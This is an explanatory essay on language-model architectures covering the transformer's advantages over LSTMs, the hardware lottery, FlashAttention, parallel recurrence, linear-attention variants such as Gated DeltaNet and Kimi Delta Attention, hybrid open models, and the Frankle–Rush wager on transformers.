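Supporters of the design also argue that direct access to every earlier token helps a model make use of a long passage. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, tested this by training LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but could not match them on later tokens. The LSTM's fixed-size memory would explain this, since it has far more to hold at token 900 than at token 20. Since the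 comparison went by parameters and not by training time, the speed of GPUs can't explain the gap. (It also can't show how much computation a transformer saves, which other researchers measured later.)

Finally, attention assumes very little about the data. The Vision Transformer had to learn which image patches were neighbours, and with enough photographs it did. The same design can therefore handle text, images and sound with only small changes to how the input becomes tokens.

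*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues more broadly that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

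The results of Kaplan and colleagues fit this argument well. Doubling a transformer's parameters cut its prediction error by about 5%, as long as data and training time didn't limit it, and the trend held over several orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

However, Sutton never mentions transformers, and his example of a general method in vision is convolution. A supporter of transformers could reply that convolution's preference for neighbouring values was the next assumption to discard. That reply works for photographs, but much less well for outlining tumours, where convolutional networks still lead after pretraining on 2.1 million scans. Sutton was writing about the long run and gave no date, so a case like this can't refute his argument.

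Sutton's argument also doesn't separate transformers from LSTMs very clearly. An LSTM is also a general learning method with few assumptions about language. By Sutton's standard, its main fault is that it can't use as much computation in the same time, and that limit depends partly on the hardware.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications they need. In the 2000s, researchers began using GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for video games and film graphics. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores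 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's example of a possible loser is the capsule network, a proposed alternative to ordinary convolutional networks. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Chipmakers have little reason to fix this. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies optimise for models that already have paying users.

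*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI and warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. A text diffusion model produces a passage by refining all of it in several rounds. Text diffusion is a slightly odd example, since these models can use transformers.

Hardware influenced the transformer's form of attention from the start. Bahdanau and colleagues had used a small neural network to score how well two words matched. In the 2017 transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues used a dot product instead because highly optimised code for matrix multiplication made it much faster in practice. This choice also led them to divide by √d, which the dot product needed on long vectors.

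### Why GPUs suit attention better than an LSTM

A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the A100, a data-centre GPU. Its main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The fast memory on the chip delivers about 19 terabytes per second but holds only about 21 megabytes, split among 108 processing units.

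A program therefore runs fast when it does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches. Suppose a layer has a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of weights. Applying it to one token takes 2 million operations and moves about a million numbers, so the GPU does two operations per number. Applying it to 1,000 tokens together takes 2 billion operations but moves only 3 million numbers, counting weights, inputs and outputs, so the GPU does about 670 operations per number.

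A transformer benefits from these large multiplications during training, but the part of an LSTM that uses the previous hidden state does not. Processing 64 texts at once lets the LSTM reuse each weight 64 times, which helps but is still far below 1,000.

*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem. A GPU divides a multiplication among its processing units, and each unit produces one piece of the new hidden state. Every unit needs the whole state for the next token, so at every token the pieces have to go out to main memory and back, and the units have to wait for one another. Some newer software avoids this by keeping small blocks of the state on the chip, but it wastes computation when few texts are processed together.

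### How FlashAttention reduced memory traffic

Attention also had a memory problem. The standard program wrote the full table of scores to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote out the weights and read those back too. For one layer with 16 heads processing 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the table has about 1.07 billion entries and takes up over 2 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, gives the same result without storing the full table. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the on-chip memory and finishes the work on one block before loading the next. Softmax divides by a total over all the tokens, which the program doesn't have until the end, so it keeps running totals.

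Take the earlier example of "Anna slept, she", where the scaled scores were 2, 0 and 1. Suppose the first block contains "Anna" and "slept". The program computes e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1.00, and stores their sum, 8.39, along with the weighted sum of the values, 7.39 × (10, 0) + 1.00 × (0, 10) = (73.9, 10). The second block contains "she" and adds e¹ = 2.72 to the first total and 2.72 × (5, 5) to the second. The totals are now 11.11 and (87.5, 23.6), and dividing one by the other gives (7.88, 2.12), as before. (The real program also subtracts the highest score so far, so that the exponentials don't become too large, and corrects the totals when a higher score turns up.)

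In training, the program also needs the weights again to compute the gradient. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, which adds arithmetic but saves memory traffic. On an A100, with the dimensions above, the results were:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, billions of operations | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic, gigabytes | 40.3 | 4.4 |
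| Time, milliseconds | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention ran almost six times as fast as standard attention, even though it did 13% more arithmetic. Its arithmetic still grows with the square of the sequence's length, but the extra memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length.

Researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention that needed less arithmetic, but many ran no faster in practice, and few people used them. Up to 512 tokens, FlashAttention was faster than every approximate method that Dao and colleagues tested, and some of those methods began to overtake it only beyond about 1,000 tokens. Better software gave full attention a large advantage without changing what it computes, which strongly supports Hooker's view that software helps determine which designs succeed.

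### How software and skills build up around one design

Engineers have kept improving FlashAttention for each generation of chips. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the third version gains speed by using 8-bit numbers, but this doesn't work on older GPUs. The fourth version is for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which doubled the speed of matrix multiplication while other operations improved more slowly. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the exponentials in the softmax then became a bottleneck, so this version approximates them with polynomials instead of relying on the chip's own unit for exponentials. Even chips made for AI therefore don't fit attention perfectly.

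This work continues. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report an average gain of 7.3% over the fourth version of FlashAttention, although one of the four kinds of calculation they timed became 1.5% slower. *AVO* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for improvements, says that further gains require deep hardware expertise and a lot of repetitive testing. Few teams will put that much effort into a design with hardly any users.

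New designs also have to fit the software people already run. *GatedFWA* (2025) calls FlashAttention the default in current language-model software and warns that methods that don't use it risk being less relevant in practice. Sliding-window attention fits easily because FlashAttention can skip the blocks outside the window. A linear recurrent layer needs its own GPU programs, called kernels, and its own support in the software that serves models to users. The Chinese company MiniMax ran into infrastructure problems of this kind with its hybrid models.

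### Whether fitting the hardware is a merit

Supporters of the design can answer that running well on real machines is part of what makes a design good. Memory is slow compared with arithmetic on both GPUs and TPUs, so an algorithm that uses each number many times has an advantage on nearly all current hardware. No one had tuned chips for transformers in 2017, and LSTMs had the same GPUs and a longer history of software support, but the transformer still beat Google's LSTM system in translation. Tuning hardware and software for transformers can therefore explain some of their later lead but not that first success.

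Hooker's argument, though, requires only that chips already favoured matrix multiplication and that designs based on other operations never got a fair test, not that chips were made for transformers. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, partly to create a market for them. It adds that chip design follows the currently dominant approach. If so, the good fit between today's chips and transformers is partly a result of the transformer's success, and is weak evidence about what caused that success.

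### Recurrence that trains in parallel

The best test of the hardware explanation is to change recurrence so that it suits a GPU and see what happens. The usual tool is the parallel scan, an algorithm that computer scientists had described by 1990. It works for recurrences of the form

vₜ = aₜvₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where all the values of a and b are available in advance. Two steps in a row then amount to one step of the same form. Doing (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) is the same as doing (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂).

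Suppose every a is 0.5, the values of b are 4, 2, 6 and 1, and v starts at 0. Computing v step by step gives 4, 4, 8 and 5. A parallel scan merges steps 1 and 2 into (0.25, 4) and, at the same time, steps 3 and 4 into (0.25, 4). Merging those two gives (0.0625, 5), so the scan reaches the last value, 5, in two rounds instead of four steps. For 1,024 tokens, it takes ten rounds.

An LSTM can't use this directly, because its gates depend on the previous hidden state, so the values of a and b aren't available in advance. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, removed that dependence. They started from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified LSTM from 2014, and reduced it to

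- gate: zₜ = σ(Wᶻxₜ)
- candidate content: h̃ₜ = Wʰxₜ
- new hidden state: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

In this version, called minGRU, the gate and the candidate depend only on the current token. Its training step was 175 times as fast as a GRU's at 512 tokens and 1,324 times as fast at 4,096. The real advantage is smaller, because Feng and colleagues wrote both networks in plain PyTorch, a standard programming library, instead of using its highly optimised built-in GRU. minGRU used about 88% more memory than the GRU.

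The change makes a single layer less capable. On a task that required copying selected tokens and ignoring the rest, one layer of minGRU got 37% right. Two layers got 97% and three got 99.5%, because a second layer's gates can respond to earlier tokens through the first layer's output. On a small test with Shakespeare's works, minGRU reached a loss of 1.548 after 575 training steps, while a transformer took 2,000 steps to reach 1.547. That is impressive for such a simple network, but one author's works are far too little text to show how well minGRU would work in a large language model.

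Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran a larger test in *ParaRNN* that keeps more of the original recurrence. They guess all the hidden states at once and measure how far each is from what the recurrence would give. They then replace the recurrence with a linear approximation, solve it with a parallel scan, and repeat with the improved guess. Three rounds were enough, and the method was up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program.

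With 7 billion parameters, Danieli and colleagues' LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and their GRU 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2. The LSTM's lower perplexity than the transformer's doesn't prove that LSTMs are better, because the recurrent models also had convolution and gating layers from Mamba, and all four models scored close to random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. To keep the calculation manageable, Danieli and colleagues stopped the numbers in the hidden state from mixing inside the recurrent layer. Mishra and colleagues object that this greatly reduces what the layer can compute, and that a new design might need many more than three rounds.

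Still, these results show that recurrent networks are slow to train only when each step depends nonlinearly on the previous one, and even then partial workarounds exist. Researchers had applied parallel scans to linear recurrent networks by 2018, only a year after the transformer appeared, so timing may have mattered a great deal to the transformer's spread.

LSTMs' trouble with later tokens is harder to explain by GPUs. Mishra and colleagues argue that older recurrent networks do badly mainly because their memory is too small. An LSTM's state is a vector, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet keep a much larger matrix. In their tests, nonlinear networks with vector states scored about 20 points lower on retrieving information from real texts. So LSTMs' small states probably caused part of the gap that Kaplan and colleagues found. But networks with matrix states still trail transformers on retrieval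 because their memory, though larger, is fixed in size.

Mishra and colleagues' own network, M²RNN, combines a matrix state with nonlinear recurrence. Each step is then a dense matrix multiplication, which GPUs handle well, but the steps still have to run in order. *ParaTTT* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of the design, and Mishra and colleagues suggest using such layers sparingly, perhaps only one in a model.

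### Converting trained transformers

If people keep using transformers because of the investment already made in them, another design should benefit from inheriting that investment. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) convert a transformer to Mamba because starting again with Mamba would mean giving up both what researchers know about training transformers and the many trained ones that are freely available.

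*Attention to Mamba*, a paper from a team at Apple, describes converting Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion parameters, into a modified Mamba model by distillation. Training a Mamba model to copy a transformer directly had worked badly in earlier studies, so the method has two stages. The first trains a linear form of attention to imitate the original softmax attention. The second initializes the Mamba model from the result and continues the distillation. The final model has no attention layers and reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original. The gaps were larger on tasks that rely on recalling something from the input.

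That is a small loss for replacing the whole attention mechanism, and it suggests that much of what a transformer learns doesn't depend on keeping attention. But the result comes from one fairly small model, and a perplexity close to the original's can hide the recall problem, because most tokens are easy to predict from the last few words.

Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, therefore replace only some of a transformer's full-attention layers with linear attention. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, do this with Qwen3, a family of open transformers from Alibaba. Choosing which layers to keep is hard because a 28-layer model that keeps seven full-attention layers allows about 1.2 million combinations. Their method gives each layer an adjustable mix of the two kinds of attention and tunes all the layers' mixes together on a retrieval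 task. It needed 20 million tokens to choose the layers, compared with 20 billion or more for two earlier methods. By November, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, had a more accurate version that took between 0.72 and 3.57 GPU-hours for models of up to 8 billion parameters. These figures exclude the further training that the converted model needs afterwards.

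Lock-in is real, but switching away from transformers is getting cheaper. The ByteDance researchers call training a good hybrid from scratch prohibitively expensive. Training a good transformer from scratch is expensive too, but someone has already paid for that. As long as converting a trained transformer is cheaper than training a hybrid from scratch, even a model with mostly linear layers will depend on someone having trained a transformer first.

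## The view that recurrence and convolution are returning inside transformers

Hybrid models like the ones ByteDance makes by conversion have become common. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) call hybrids the leading paradigm among the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that everyone seems to be taking up the idea at once. Lambert helped build a hybrid, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he acknowledges that the first wave of hybrids, in late 2023, were hard to implement and train and did worse as developers made them bigger.

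On this view, transformers replaced recurrent and convolutional networks as complete designs, but recurrence and convolution are returning as parts of the transformer. They fit easily because attention without its softmax is mathematically a recurrent network.

### Attention without the softmax

The total that softmax divides by depends on the current query and every earlier key, so a transformer has to go through its whole key-value cache for each new token. Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, starts by deleting the softmax. The output for token t is then a plain sum over the earlier tokens, and the terms can be regrouped:

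oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · qₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and vkᵀ is a matrix that contains every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The bracket on the right doesn't involve the current query, so the program can build it up as it reads. With S for the running total, the layer becomes

- write: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ
- read: oₜ = Sₜqₜ

This is linear attention, and it is also a recurrent network whose hidden state is the matrix S. The matrix stays the same size however long the text gets.

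In the earlier example of "Anna slept, she", adding the three matrices gives S, with rows (15, 0, 10, 5) and (5, 10, 0, 15). The query for "she", after halving, is (1, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying S by it gives (25, 5). Weighting the three values by their scores of 2, 0 and 1 gives the same result, but with S the program no longer needs the separate keys and values. Dividing by the sum of the scores gives (8.33, 1.67), which is close to the (7.88, 2.12) that softmax produced.

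Softmax and linear attention don't always give such close results. For scores of 8 and 4, softmax gives the first token 55 times as much weight as the second, while linear attention gives it only twice as much. Softmax can pick out one token from thousands, but linear attention tends to blend them. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) reports that plain linear attention is far worse than a transformer at modelling language.

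Because this recurrence is linear, it can be trained in parallel. In practice, programs split the text into chunks and pass S from one chunk to the next. They process each chunk with large matrix multiplications, which are similar to those in ordinary attention and run efficiently on GPUs.

### Why the memory blurs, and the delta rule

A matrix can keep values fully separate only if their keys are at right angles to one another. One recent hybrid uses keys with 96 entries, which allow at most 96 such directions. A text of 32,768 tokens has 341 times that many keys, so keys must overlap, and reading one value also brings back parts of others. Yang and colleagues call these memory collisions.

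A simpler problem arises when the same key comes up twice. Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, and the layer stores both numbers under the same key, a vector of length one. Linear attention adds the second value to the first, so a query for x returns 8.

The delta rule, which dates from 1960, fixes this by reading before it writes. The layer looks up the key and gets 3, compares that with the new value of 5, and adds only the difference of 2. The next query returns 5. In full, the rule is

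Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. With β at 1 the new value replaces the old one, and with β at 0.5 the query would return 4, halfway between them. Dborin shows that the same formula is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the stored value and the new one. A layer with the delta rule is therefore training a tiny linear model on the text as it reads.

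The repair is only partial when keys overlap without being identical. Suppose the layer stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under (0.6, 0.8). Linear attention returns 6 for the first key and 6.8 for the second, so both are wrong. With β set to 1, the delta rule returns 5 for the second key but 4.92 for the first, which should still be 3. The newest entry is always right at this setting, but writing it can change what the layer returns for older entries with similar keys.

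### Forgetting, and where Mamba fits

Another way to keep the memory from filling up is to let it fade. Mamba does this. It grew out of state-space models, which describe how a system changes over time, and its developers weren't trying to simplify attention. Yet its second version, Mamba-2, amounts to linear attention with one extra number:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and has the same function as the LSTM's forget gate. Unlike the LSTM's gate, it doesn't depend on the previous state, so Mamba-2 can still train in parallel.

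Mamba-2 has to fade everything in a head's memory by the same factor, even if only one item is out of date. A network with the delta rule, called DeltaNet, has the opposite weakness. It can correct one item precisely but has no quick way to clear its memory when the text changes subject. Yang and colleagues combined the two in Gated DeltaNet:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, goes one step further and gives each entry of the key its own forgetting gate. If all those gates are equal, KDA turns back into Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out.

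An invented example shows how the rules differ. The memory holds 3 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1), and a new token writes 5 under (1, 0). In the rules that use them, β is 1 and α is 0.5, except that KDA's two gates are 0.5 and 1.

| Layer | Value returned for (1, 0) | Value returned for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 8 | 7 |
| Mamba-2 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| DeltaNet | 5 | 7 |
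| Gated DeltaNet | 5 | 3.5 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 5 | 7 |

Gated DeltaNet could also have kept the 7 by leaving α at 1, but then it couldn't have forgotten anything else at that step. KDA can keep some parts of the memory and fade others, but it still has a single β for each write, so it can't correct some parts more strongly than others.

Yang and colleagues tested three of these designs at 1.3 billion parameters by hiding an item in a long text and asking the model to find it. The scores below are percentages for texts of about 4,000 tokens.

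| Layer | Pass-key | Number | Long random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

Combining the two mechanisms helped most with retrieving the number, where DeltaNet's memory probably filled up with the surrounding text. But Gated DeltaNet's score on that task fell to 29.6 when the text grew to 8,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. Better update rules delay the failure of a fixed-size memory but don't prevent it, which is the main reason developers keep some full attention.

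Researchers at Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, found similar evidence when they compared a finished hybrid, their Olmo Hybrid, with a transformer token by token. The hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, and at working out which person a pronoun refers to. Its advantage almost disappeared on words and phrases repeated from earlier in the input, which a full-attention layer can look up.

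### How much memory a hybrid saves

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory that one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model needs after 32,768 tokens, with each number stored in two bytes. A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly over a million bytes.

| Layer | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 268.4 million | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention | 67.1 million | 128 MiB |
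| Grouped-query attention with a 4,096-token window | 8.39 million | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.55 million | 1.05 MiB |

The first figure comes from storing a key and a value, each 128 numbers long, for each of 32 heads at every token. Gated DeltaNet stores one 192 × 96 matrix for each of its 30 heads, and the amount stored would be the same after a million tokens.

A Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 485 times less memory than a multi-head attention layer, but a model that combines the two saves far less overall, because its attention layers take up nearly all the memory. Four multi-head attention layers need 2,048 MiB. Replacing three of them with Gated DeltaNet layers cuts the total to 515 MiB, about a quarter as much. No improvement to the recurrent layers could reduce it much further.

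The saving is smaller still compared with sliding windows. Three windowed layers and one full layer, all with grouped-query attention, need 176 MiB. Replacing the windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet reduces this to 131 MiB, about a quarter less. Memory alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer recurrence to a sliding window. A better reason is that a recurrent layer can carry some information forward from the whole text, while a windowed layer has no direct access to anything more than 4,096 tokens back. Merrill and colleagues also report that their hybrid learned from less data than the sliding-window model it was based on.

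The savings matter to users. Bandarkar and colleagues ran retrieval tests at 128,000 tokens on a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The hybrid Qwen3.5 completed 25 of 40 tests before running out of memory, while the earlier, full-attention Qwen3 completed one. Tests at 64,000 tokens took 13.5 hours with a small hybrid version of IBM's Granite 4.0 and 61.5 hours with a small version that is an ordinary transformer.

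### Which open models are hybrids

Raschka names Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in 2025, as the first prominent hybrid close to a flagship model. It repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer. Alibaba then used the same pattern in Qwen3.5, its main series for 2026, which suggests it considered the experiment a success.

The largest hybrid in this survey is Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers are KDA and 24 are full attention. Every fourth layer is full attention, as is the last. The full attention layers use the compressed multi-head latent form, which reduces the cache to 22.9 gibibytes (GiB, about a billion bytes each) for a million tokens. If all 93 layers were full attention layers of this form, the cache would be about 89 GiB.

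| Model | Cheaper layers | Cheaper layers for each full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention | about 3 |
| Ring-mini-linear 2.0 | Lightning Attention | 4 |
| Ling 2.6 Flash | Lightning Attention | 7 |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | Mamba-2 | 9 |

| Olmo 3 | sliding window | 3 |
| Gemma 3 | sliding window | 5 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash | sliding window | 5 |

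Lightning Attention is a form of linear attention in which the influence of earlier text fades at a fixed rate, whatever the text contains. Nvidia's Nemotron models are hybrids too, according to Bandarkar and colleagues.

The last three models in the table achieve the same savings more conservatively, without a recurrent memory. Google's Gemma 2 alternated layers of full attention with layers limited to a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 moved to five windowed layers for each full one and cut the window to 1,024 tokens, with only a slight loss in quality in Google's tests. In DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, a small scoring component ranks the earlier tokens, and attention then uses only the highest-ranked ones.

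Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of architecture diagrams, gives a rough idea of how common hybrids are. It listed 102 models on September 5, 2026. Judging by their families, 16 of them (about 16%) combine linear recurrent layers with attention: six Qwen models from Qwen3-Next onwards, five Nemotrons, three Lings and two Kimis. Liquid AI's three LFM2.5 models, which combine attention with short convolutions, bring the share of hybrids to 19%.

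This estimate assumes that newer models such as Qwen3.8 kept their predecessors' design, and it may miss a few hybrids from smaller developers. The gallery also includes models as old as GPT-2. Of its last 20 entries, which are mostly the newest, five are hybrids by the same reasoning.

So "leading paradigm" is too strong a description of what most developers do. Bandarkar and colleagues count the MiniMax family among the hybrids, although Raschka describes MiniMax M2.5 as a very classic design with only grouped-query attention. The phrase is more accurate for the largest releases, since Alibaba, Nvidia and Moonshot have all put recurrent layers in their main models. It can't be checked against the best closed models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish their layer designs.

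Most hybrids begin with several recurrent layers, but Bandarkar and colleagues found little published reasoning for this order. They distilled full-attention models into hybrids with different layer orders, using text in many languages. The alternatives they tried all started with a full-attention layer, and all beat the standard order, learning up to 2.5 times as fast. Models trained from scratch might behave differently.

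### What else has changed inside these models

Because the recurrent layers read tokens in order, they now provide the order information that used to come from position vectors. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) reports that K3 has no position encoding in any layer and calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of without it.

Convolution has come back too, on a much smaller scale. In Moonshot's diagram of K3 on the Kimi blog, the query, key and value each pass through a short convolution before they reach the KDA memory. Such convolutions typically cover about four tokens. They let the key for "York" include information from the "New" before it, so the layer stores "New York" under a different key from the "York" in "Duke of York". This matters more for a memory that blurs similar keys together than for full attention.

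A short convolution adds few weights because each filter usually works on one entry of the vector at a time. In a layer of width 512, filters four tokens wide on the query, key and value add 6,144 weights, compared with about a million in the layer's four main matrices. Raschka also lists short convolutions among the features of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab. These filters supplement the layer that moves information over long distances, whereas the convolutional networks of 2017 relied mainly on convolution for this.

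In K3, Moonshot has replaced attention with recurrence in most places where information moves between tokens, but it has also introduced attention between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. K3 instead uses "attention residuals", which weight each earlier layer's contribution by attention scores. They add about 4% to the cost of training the model and 2% to the cost of running it, and Raschka notes that they bring a small but consistent improvement.

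Moonshot says K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. That figure combines the effects of the new layers, sparser feed-forward parts, and better training methods and data, so it doesn't measure how much recurrence alone contributed.

### Whether a hybrid is still a transformer

Whether a hybrid counts as a transformer depends on which part of the design defines one. A hybrid keeps the stack of identical-looking blocks, the residual connections and the feed-forward layers. Merrill and colleagues were able to replace an attention head with a Gated DeltaNet head and keep the usual queries, keys and values. If these features define a transformer, a hybrid is a transformer with some new parts.

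If a transformer is defined by its ability to look up any earlier token, a hybrid is a transformer in about a quarter of its layers and a recurrent network in the rest.

People who bet on these questions have had to define "transformer", and their attempts show that the term is hard to define. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the mixing between tokens. Kimi K3 would easily qualify. A model built mostly from Mamba-2 might not, even though Mamba-2 is linear attention with a gate, so whether a model qualifies could depend on which research tradition named its layers. If every form of linear attention counts, a purely recurrent network could qualify as a transformer, and it is hard to imagine what could replace transformers under so broad a definition.

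Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* sets a different standard. A new design counts as a replacement only if it differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. All the hybrids in the table fall far short of that standard.

Bandarkar and colleagues measured how similarly a model represents the same sentence in different languages at each layer. In ordinary transformers, the similarity rises smoothly and then falls. In recurrent hybrids, it jumps near each full-attention layer, most sharply near the first. Models with sliding windows show no such jumps. This suggests that recurrent layers change how a model organises its processing, while sliding windows have little effect on it. The finding supports treating recurrent hybrids as a distinct kind of model, but four pairs of models, most of them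 imperfectly matched, aren't enough to settle the matter.

The share of layers of each type is probably the most useful description of a model for tracking which architectures have replaced which. "Transformer" then covers models whose layers all use some form of softmax attention, and "hybrid" covers the rest.

### The wager between Frankle and Rush

A bet between two researchers depends on this definition. In 2022, Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition, and one trader there complained that the wager's own website gives no further details. The website doesn't define "Transformer-like" or list the benchmarks.

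Rush explained his side of the bet in Potts's *Podcast episode* (October 2022). He had been impressed by S4, a state-space model that Albert Gu had worked on, and wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new. But he already expected to lose, because training a very large model means planning years ahead, so developers avoid big changes, and chipmakers then build for the design that everyone uses. When Potts asked whether a diffusion-based image generator made mostly of transformer blocks would count, Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

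He was partly right about S4. Research on S4 led to Mamba, and 36 of the 40 layers in Granite 4.0 H Micro now use Mamba-2. But these layers work alongside attention, an outcome the bet hardly allows for.

Neither man seems to have said publicly how hybrids should count. The closest thing to a ruling is a secondhand account of Rush's answer to a trader on Manifold, who asked about mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. Rush reportedly said that such a model is a transformer if its experts are transformers. A similarly generous reading would count most hybrids as transformers.

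Forecasters expect Frankle to win. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, put his chance at 64%, while 19 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site that opened its own version of the question in 2024, put it at 98%. The Metaculus figure is higher even though its question asks about "transformer models", a stricter condition than "Transformer-like". Neither figure is much help in predicting how the parties to the bet would treat a hybrid.

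Frankle will probably win on any ordinary reading. If the leading closed models are transformers, he wins outright. If they turn out to be hybrids, they still contain attention and resemble transformers in most other respects. Rush would clearly win only if a model without attention led most language benchmarks within weeks. The only clear example of an attention-free model in Raschka's gallery is xLSTM, a 7-billion-parameter descendant of the LSTM.

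## The dispute over whether the transformer limits current AI

Frankle and Rush bet on whether transformers would stay ahead of other designs. A separate dispute is whether the leading design is good enough to reach human-level AI. On May 5, 2026, Pathway, a company developing an alternative to the transformer, staged this dispute in San Francisco as a mock boxing match. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight researchers who introduced the transformer, defended it. His opponents were Llion Jones, another of the eight, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway, and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI. According to Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), a "clapometer" was to pick the winner.

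The audience was Pathway's own, and applause isn't evidence in any case. One of the moderators was Pathway's chief executive. *Inside a Neolab*, an announcement of another Pathway event, lists Kaiser among the company's backers, so even he, the transformer's defender, had a stake in a rival.

Only some of the critics' complaints are about the transformer itself. These concern how the network moves information between tokens. Other complaints are about the training objective, which is the quantity that training optimizes, or about the system around the model, such as its tools and whether developers keep training it after release.

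### LeCun's case against predicting tokens

Brown University (2026) reported in April that Yann LeCun had dismissed as "complete BS" the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion to build "world models", systems that predict how their surroundings will change and what their own actions will do. LeCun helped invent convolutional networks, but he isn't calling for a return to them.

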